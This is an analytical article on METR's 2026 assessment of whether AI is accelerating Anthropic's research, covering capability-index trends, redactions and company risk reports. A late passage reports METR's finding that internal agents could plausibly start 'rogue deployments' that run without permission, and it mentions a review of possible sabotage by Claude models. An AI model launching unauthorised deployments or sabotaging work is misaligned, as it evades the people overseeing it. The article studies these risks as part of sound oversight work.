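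METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it worked closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best-informed people on the subject. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Their help presumably saved METR from many misreadings, but it also means that Anthropic's own specialists prepared some of the evidence METR saw.

METR depends on AI companies for access more than for money. NDTV reported that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic gave it free tokens for this project, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's *Updates* records that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could easily manage without one company's tokens. But it could not do an assessment like this without a company's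 cooperation, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future because of its willingness to criticise redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one of its team members a job during or before the project. The team member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew this part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore did not verify the division that Anthropic had published in September.

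### Turning scores into a rate

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. To measure speed, METR needed a date for each model as well as a score. For an unreleased model it used the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it. It then compared the slope of the scores on either side of October 2025:

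acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of recent progress would have taken about 1.9 years at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change (29 / 1.9).

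This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scoring method adds more uncertainty, because an index has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a model solves 70% of a benchmark where its predecessor solved 60%. A small gain in ability is enough to explain the rise if many of the tasks were only slightly too hard for the predecessor, but if few were, the new model must be much better. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

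The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR knew these models only by code names created for the assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, along with a much older one called Unreleased 2022.

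The new models raised the estimate by 0.2 and helped METR distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The table compares the two possibilities, using round numbers close to the real rates. In both, Anthropic gained 15 points a year until October 2025.

| Points gained since October 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
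| The pace rises to 29 points a year | 14.5 | 21.8 | 29 |
| One jump of 7 points by April, then the old pace | 14.5 | 18.3 | 22 |

In April, nobody could have distinguished a lasting change from a jump alone. By October, the predictions of these two explanations differ by seven points, and only recent models can show which is right. Anthropic's unreleased models scored high enough that METR thought a lasting change was more plausible.

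There may have been both a jump and faster progress afterwards. dprkay, who had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways, found that the data also fit quite well if Mythos brought a jump and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also noted that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. This could mean that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than their number suggests, and much of the case against a single jump depends on Model 4.

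### From 1.9 to "about twice"

METR's headline conclusion is a judgement based on all the evidence it saw, including evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project thought that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range extends lower than the confidence interval, which is sensible because the result depends heavily on the choice of method. The team did not fully agree even after seeing the internal data.

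The conclusion went against what METR had expected. The German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives METR's reasoning. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and past progress had depended on ever more computing power, so a company that wanted to go clearly faster would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. Other informed people had also expected less. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks before the assessment, had already put it at 1.5 times or more.

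METR's conclusion is slightly more credible because METR had not expected to reach it. But people who change their minds after seeing private evidence can overcorrect, and outsiders cannot tell from the published material whether METR did.

### Why more computing power doesn't explain it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown enormously, provided that it had been growing just as fast before.

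A simplified model makes the distinction clear. Suppose that a model's score rises by a fixed amount whenever training compute is multiplied by a given factor:

score = *a* + *b* × log(training compute)

If a company multiplies its training compute by four every year and gains 15 points a year, its progress is fast but steady. To gain 30 points a year from compute alone, it would have to multiply its compute by 16 every year (4 × 4). A change that large would stand out in the company's records, and METR had figures for training compute in many areas.

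The speed-up could also come from computing power used for experiments that never become part of a finished model, or from better hires, methods or data. Brinsa reports that one researcher METR interviewed called hiring probably the biggest factor. METR could examine this explanation because it had data on headcount and on which staff had contributed to which advances, but others can't do so from the evidence it made public.

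### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. It reached this figure by judgment, after ruling out faster growth in training compute, weighing other possible causes, and considering what staff said about their work. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments had never been worth doing when each idea took one or two days of work. With AI assistance, the researchers now tried far more ideas. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

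The guess applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's research. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1. Without the added help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2). The same calculation at the outer values of METR's range gives quite different results:

| Present pace compared with the old one | Pace without the added AI help | Speed-up due to AI |
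|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

AI's total effect is probably a little larger, because Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025 and the old pace includes that help.

METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. This complicates the simple picture of one steady pace before October 2025 and a faster one after it. If AI now contributes much more than it did at the start but the pace has stayed the same, the contribution from other factors must have shrunk by about as much. This could happen if, for example, a new training method brought large gains at first and smaller ones later. The pace may also have kept rising, with data too noisy to show it. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased again recently.

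METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reported.

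METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions and probably did not think about their answers for long. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial in which software developers believed that AI had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is little guide to their usefulness in 2026, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is a good reason for caution. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its small sample and its framing.

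Even accurate answers would not measure the company's progress, because faster staff may still have to wait for computing power, and some of their experiments will fail. If employees worked 12 times faster, progress would be 2.9 times as fast under Redwood Research's guess about the effect of faster labour, and 1.6 times as fast under its reading of Anthropic's estimate. Staff claims of being 12 times as productive are therefore consistent with METR's estimate but do not confirm it precisely.

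### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade. Most research is not so well specified. Someone has to decide which question to ask, notice when a surprising result is an error, and judge when to give up on an idea. METR said it might be overstating the acceleration if progress on such messy work had been slower, according to an Associated Press report that NewsBreak carried.

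One reason to expect a difference is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and these are also the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark. A developer that puts a lot of effort into reinforcement learning may therefore improve fastest at what the AECI measures. Naam makes the same complaint about benchmarks generally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He left Anthropic largely out of his analysis because it had not published data as detailed as OpenAI's on how its agents perform at real work. Such data would be the obvious way to check METR's conclusion.

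Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly everything in them. As a result, the scores of the newest models, which matter most to the estimate, depend on a small number of hard tasks.

The error could also go the other way. METR noted that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. A model that goes from completing 90% of a job to 99% gains little on a benchmark, but the improvement may let a company stop checking the model's work.

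### A slow start, or late arrival?

Acceleration here is the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier one, so a low earlier rate makes it larger. METR saw reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 had been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times, though Anthropic's current pace would be the same.

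After METR's assessment came out, the AI writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The writer argued that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose own pace doubled, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, a change visible in its public models alone. On this account, each company's pace doubled once, at different times.

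Nobody attributes OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's doubling should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, more than to the acceleration itself. OpenAI's history shows that a company can double its pace and keep it up without much help from AI. METR already accepts part of this, since it gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. It also had figures on training compute and reinforcement learning, so it would have noticed if Anthropic had suddenly started spending far more on this kind of training. But better methods need no extra computing power, and outsiders can't see how METR ruled them out.

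If Anthropic was catching up on one training method, its pace should hold roughly steady or slow as the method's gains run out. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless something else slows it. One year of scores is too little to decide between the two explanations, especially since METR's fit assumes a constant pace after October 2025.

### Whether anything will slow it down

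METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment.

Without a bottleneck, progress can continue. Whether it speeds up depends on whether better AI increases the speed of research by more than the amount of research needed for the next gain grows. Suppose a gain of 15 points makes research 60% faster, but the next 15 points require 40% more research. The next gain will take 88% as long as the last one (1.4 / 1.6), and the pace will keep rising. If the same gain makes research only 40% faster and the next one requires 60% more research, each step will take longer than the one before. METR had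 not observed strong diminishing returns, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

Mowshowitz went further and wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. METR's evidence gives limited support for a date like that. Anthropic's AI was still mostly assisting people, and doing the most important research unaided could be much harder than the steps before it. METR also warned that it might be missing important bottlenecks. It had about eleven weeks to look for them, and some shortages may start to matter only if the pace doubles.

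### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the public version at its sole discretion. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The same terms governed METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's own account of these risks.

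METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had received, leaving a summary. Readers are left with something like this:

| Question | What the public can see | What is missing |
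|---|---|---|
| Has progress accelerated? | AECI estimates and their ranges, and approximate training dates for code-named models | Intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and separate figures for each stage of training |
| How much is due to AI? | METR's guess of 80%, poll averages and some remarks from interviews | AI's share at each stage of training |
| Can it continue? | METR's view that it saw no significant bottleneck | Details of the possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

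The first answer is the easiest for the public to examine. Anyone who accepts the AECI scores can fit different trend lines to them, as dprkay did, or dispute the starting date. On the cause of the acceleration and its future, people mostly have to decide whether they trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions kept METR from sharing more detailed estimates of the acceleration itself.

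The missing figures for each stage would be especially useful. Readers would expect a different future if pretraining had sped up threefold and later training hardly at all than if the reverse were true. The figures would also help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If nostalgebraist is right, the change in late 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning.

The redacted evidence was important to METR's conclusion but not decisive. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that this evidence made its case stronger, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Another careful group might have read the same documents and settled on 1.5 times, or attributed half the acceleration to AI.

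METR said that its report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal on such an important matter.

### The argument over the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended them on the day METR published. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still weighing it.

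McCandlish's argument is strong for some of the material. If Anthropic has found a training method that doubles the value of its chips, describing it would help every competitor, including those that spend less on safety. The argument is weaker for summary numbers, because knowing how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving would show a rival that such improvement is possible, but not how to achieve it. OpenAI published its pretraining losses less than three weeks later, so at least one competitor thought it could publish broadly similar results without revealing too much.

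Critics also objected to the division of power. Brinsa observed that METR controlled the conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence, and argued that the main issue was how little outsiders saw, and how late. He pointed out that METR had recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Anthropic couldn't make METR say that the acceleration was small, but it could decide which facts others had when they debated METR's conclusion, and it had a commercial interest in that decision.

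Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and preferred a redacted report to none. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought the subpoena should cover METR's full report. If Congress kept the evidence confidential, a subpoena would let people outside both organisations examine it without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. McCandlish promised something more modest, a report within weeks containing Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, and Anthropic would again decide what to include.

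## Company risk reports and the outside reviews of them

In the year before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, the company often described its own speed in public. Many of these statements are in its risk reports, which cover the whole company, including models that only staff use. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to its system cards. METR saw private evidence when it reviewed the passages on automated research in the February and August 2026 reports, so readers can compare what Anthropic told the public with what a better-informed outsider concluded.

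### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to fully automate research in fields such as energy, robotics or AI, and that this was enough to keep the risk low.

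Anthropic's own tests could hardly rule out any more that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out a match if the score had been below 0.6.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none of the 16 thought this more likely than not. Staff said the model couldn't manage itself on ambiguous tasks lasting a week and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

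Anthropic also estimated its pace by asking how much more computing power each model would have needed to match its successor. Its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". METR later dated the start of the faster trend to October 2025, only four months before Anthropic's estimate. At 29 points a year instead of 15, the company would have gained less than five extra points on its capability index by February, which is smaller than the range Epoch AI gives for a single model's score. Anthropic's statement was reasonable because the data could not yet show much of a change.

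### METR's objections

METR reviewed this part of the report between March and May. It wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

The survey's main result was nearly uninformative because the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%. The survey therefore could not rule out a 45% chance of a dangerous capability within three months, and a company facing those odds should prepare for it urgently.

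The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff that it was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought these cues might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

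Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted these people directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think the company had applied strong pressure. But following up with only one side can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose a fifth of the people on each side had misread the question. Correcting all the mistakes would change one of the five high answers to low and about two of the 11 low answers to high, leaving about six high answers. Correcting only the mistaken high answers would leave four.

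One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the threshold had not been met. METR considered this a significant problem with how the company presented its evidence. Anthropic was expected to correct the statement, so METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that anticipated the changes. Both versions describe the report's more serious faults.

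METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, however carefully a company words the question. In METR's own survey of AI users (2026), respondents reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. Experiments would be better than surveys, but they are becoming harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest trial with software developers had severe selection effects, and that AI might help most for the developers and tasks missing from the sample.

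Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. No survey could make this argument sufficient, because AI could greatly speed up research long before full automation. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. This would not count as full automation, but it might still make progress much faster and bring many of the same dangers. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other risky fields.

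METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Evidence from public use exists only for released models. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report didn't cover and the public couldn't try.

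METR recommended larger and more neutral surveys that let staff give any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic report measures that would show acceleration sooner, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. By November METR had seen figures for both, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version.

### From "steady" to "significantly faster"

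In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. The company did not think that AI had caused the leap. According to hugobowne's summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers. Some early claims that AI had made large research breakthroughs did not hold up when the company investigated them.

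Anthropic's other reasons were less direct. It noted that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so a high score for Mythos Preview couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself was speeding up research. Staff seemed about four times as productive, but Anthropic thought this was far too little to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research guessed instead that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

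In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and his assumption is a weak point because agents may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. Even if he was right, his estimate is of output per researcher, which is not the same as the pace of progress.

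When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July, it wrote that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic published its next risk report in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now saw signs of acceleration in automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

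The August report also disclosed capabilities, because Anthropic used it to describe an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", planned to keep it for internal use, and scored it only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. That gap is about five weeks of progress at the old rate of 15 points a year.

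A new internal test called CoBench showed a larger difference. Anthropic gives a model problems that its staff have already solved and counts how often the model finds the root cause:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2's score was more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to the replacement level. Comparisons with Mythos Preview are less reliable because Anthropic had removed the problems that model could reliably solve, which lowers its score more than the others'. Like OpenAI's success rates, CoBench scores don't show whether a model could choose its own problems.

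Staff opinion also changed. In February, Anthropic reported that no surveyed employee expected AI to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. By August, according to Mowshowitz, "substantial numbers of engineers" thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months.

### When is acceleration "dramatic"?

In May, METR objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. By August, Anthropic had a specific threshold for this. According to its August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the RSP sets the threshold at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" due to the automation of AI research. Anthropic's February recommendations to the industry had been vaguer, referring to the ability to "dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of top researchers.

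Anthropic regards the threshold as an early warning of a dangerous year, one in which AI-driven research has the same effect as multiplying computing power by between 1,000 and 10 billion. How early the warning would come depends on the normal rate of progress. If better algorithms and more chips together normally have the effect of multiplying computing power by 10 each year, doubling the pace would mean a factor of 100 (10²), and tripling it would mean 1,000 (10³), the bottom of Anthropic's danger range. Reaching the top of the range (10¹⁰) would take ten times the normal pace.

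The warning could also come late. If AI's contribution is growing quickly, the pace of progress may have well more than doubled by the time a doubling shows up in new models' scores.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the line. Mowshowitz quotes her as basing this on her reading of METR's November assessment and the RSP. But the definition leaves room for more than one reading, and METR's central figures, a pace of twice the old one with 80% of the increase due to AI, fall on different sides of the line depending on which reading is right:

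| Meaning of the threshold | Value on METR's central figures | Total pace needed to reach it, if AI's share stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The total pace is at least 2 times the old one, mostly because of AI | 2.0 times, just reached | 2 times |
| AI adds at least as much speed as the whole of the old pace | 0.8 of the old pace, not reached | 2.25 times |
| Research is at least 2 times as fast as it would be without AI | 1.7 times, not reached | about 2.7 times |

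Benzinga's summary of the August report suggests that Anthropic meant the last of these, since it compared the company's speed with what it would be without AI. In that sense, "significantly faster" but "not yet twice as fast" could still have been true in October. But METR's estimates are too uncertain to give a confident answer, whichever meaning is used.

The answer matters because the RSP lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. They include ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for signs of trouble. The company also wants its own staff to become better at breaking its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. Mowshowitz judged that it was not close to finishing all of this. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow reading of the threshold,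 although Mowshowitz expected it to take an obviously dangerous model seriously whatever the exact wording.

### The autumn estimates and METR's second verdict

The system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 brought Anthropic's public figures closer to METR's. Mowshowitz gives the Opus card's estimate as "at least a 1.5x speedup" and the Haiku card's as about 1.7x. Because the Opus figure is a minimum and the Haiku figure is a central estimate, the difference doesn't show that Anthropic sped up between the two cards.

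The Haiku figure, like METR's 1.9, is a ratio of slopes on the AECI and includes acceleration from every cause. Anthropic's threshold covers only acceleration due to AI, so even a value of 2 would not by itself mean that Anthropic had crossed it. Mowshowitz uses the word "speedup" for the Opus estimate, which could mean either the whole acceleration or AI's part in it.

METR gave its verdict on the August report in November. It had read the public report, a private version and other internal data. KSL quotes its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Set beside METR's findings, Anthropic's public statements over the year look like this:

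| 2026 | Anthropic's public position | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| February | Progress "relatively steady", with low confidence | In May: evidence inadequate, but the low risk rating correct |
| April | A leap with Mythos Preview, not caused by AI | |
| August | AI makes research significantly faster, but not twice as fast | In November: the public report understates the acceleration |
| September | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times | |
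| By early November | About 1.7 times | About 1.9 times on the same index, and about twice on all the evidence |

Every revision was upward. The company may have been accurately reporting a rising pace, or it may always have been somewhat behind the facts. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so it left out the newest models in METR's estimate, which explains part of the gap. But METR had seen the private version, and its criticism was about the acceleration already under way. The public can tell in which direction the August report was wrong, but not by how much or whether Anthropic's staff knew at the time.

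Sam McCandlish, who promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". To be useful, the promised analysis would need to give AI's share separately from the total, state which meaning of the threshold the company uses, and give the date of the newest model included.

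### Four companies' internal models in one assessment

Anthropic disclosed more about its pace than other developers did, but one company's figures can't show where the frontier is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about capabilities, internal use and the pace of progress. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary, all four confirmed that these were their most advanced models, a claim an outsider would find hard to check.

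METR assessed the companies over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March. Developers usually control when test results are published by choosing when to launch a model, but here they had to show whatever they had at the time, including any strong model they never intended to release. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information could be made public, and METR published a joint report in May.

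Publication came about nine weeks after the period ended. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons could have grown by more than 40% in that time. Nine weeks is still much shorter than the three to four months that Anthropic's July model remained out of view.

Readers learned fairly little about the models themselves. METR's main conclusion was that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. This sets rough lower and upper limits on what the unreleased models could do, but gives no score for any company. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), which is also machine-generated and should be treated with caution, gives a time horizon of two days or more, at the limit of METR's tasks. If these are eight-hour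 working days, the figure equals the 16 hours that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Avoiding comparisons probably made it easier for rivals to take part together, but readers couldn't tell whether all four had similar models or one was far ahead. This matters for the pace of progress because a company far ahead might be able to slow down safely, while four evenly matched companies might each be afraid to.

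Any company could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not mention that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether a developer missing from the report refused, withdrew or was never invited. The option to withdraw gave companies some bargaining power, even if nobody threatened to use it. METR admitted that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

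In return, METR gained more control over its text than it had in some earlier work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was about whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. For the review of the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic held a general veto over publication, which it did not use. The terms and results varied a good deal:

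| METR's work | What the companies could do | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Redact Anthropic's own report, with METR's public comments on the redactions | Small technical passages, which METR thought justified |
| Review of the February risk report, May 2026 | Redact or veto METR's review | Nothing |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Redact their own non-public information or leave silently, but not block the report | Some supporting details |
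| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw more of Anthropic's research data for the November assessment than for any other, and the company also removed the most material that time. Survey answers contain few commercial secrets, but details about how efficient a company's algorithms are could help its competitors if a reviewer revealed them.

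METR designed the four-company exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Two rounds could show how fast internal models are improving across the industry, but only if the same companies take part in both. Suppose four companies have models with time horizons of 6, 8, 10 and 16 hours, an average of 10. By the next round, the company with the 16-hour model has left without announcing it, and the others have each improved by 25%, to 7.5, 10 and 12.5 hours. The average is still 10, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that progress had stopped.

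## What the disclosures together show about the pace of progress

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, METR and Epoch AI have between them measured five things: what goes into AI research, how much of the work AI does, how often it succeeds at real tasks, how well pretrained models predict text (pretraining loss), and how finished models score on benchmarks. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of pace because they describe the models themselves. The other three describe how companies build models, so they can help explain a change of pace but can't establish that one has happened.

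| Source | Period | Measure | Result | Who checked it | Does it give a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to October 2026 | Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 0.5 to 5.7 | Nobody outside OpenAI | Yes, for the use of agents |
| Anthropic | 2026 against earlier years | Code shipped per engineer | 8 times as much | Nobody outside Anthropic | Only a ratio of two periods |
| Anthropic | February to August 2026 | Share of research work that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26% | Nobody outside Anthropic; Claude did the rating | Yes, for automation, from two values |
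| OpenAI | March to October 2026 | Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% to 46% | Nobody outside OpenAI; an AI classifier judged success | Yes, but the mix of tasks may have changed |
| Google | One period in 2026 | 80% time horizon on internal tasks | About 9 minutes, by Naam's estimate | Nobody outside Google | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to November 2026 | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | 0.99 to 0.73 | METR analysed the published values but did not measure them | Yes |
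| Epoch AI | Since late 2024 | ECI of public models | 14 to 15 points a year | Epoch AI is itself an outsider | Yes |
| OpenAI | Since August 2025 | OpenAI's version of the ECI | 16.4 points a year | Nobody outside OpenAI | Yes |
| METR | March 2024 to October 2026 | AECI, with unreleased models | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using scores from Anthropic | Yes, and a change in the rate |

The measurements that have risen most are the ones that least directly measure what the models can do. OpenAI's agents ran 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May, and their success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But the company's capability index has risen at close to the industry's usual rate. Anyone who judged the pace of progress by running time or lines of code would greatly overestimate it.

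### One index in three versions

Epoch AI's index and the in-house versions of it at OpenAI and Anthropic are the nearest thing to a common scale. The best public score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reported that scores on OpenAI's version have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025.

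The difference between OpenAI's figure and the public one is too small to mean much. Over the 15 months to November 2026, an extra 2.4 points a year adds up to 3 points, less than half the width of the range that Epoch AI gives for Gemini 3 Pro alone. OpenAI also says that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. A constant advantage would not affect the rate, but if the advantage is larger for newer models, OpenAI's rate is too high.

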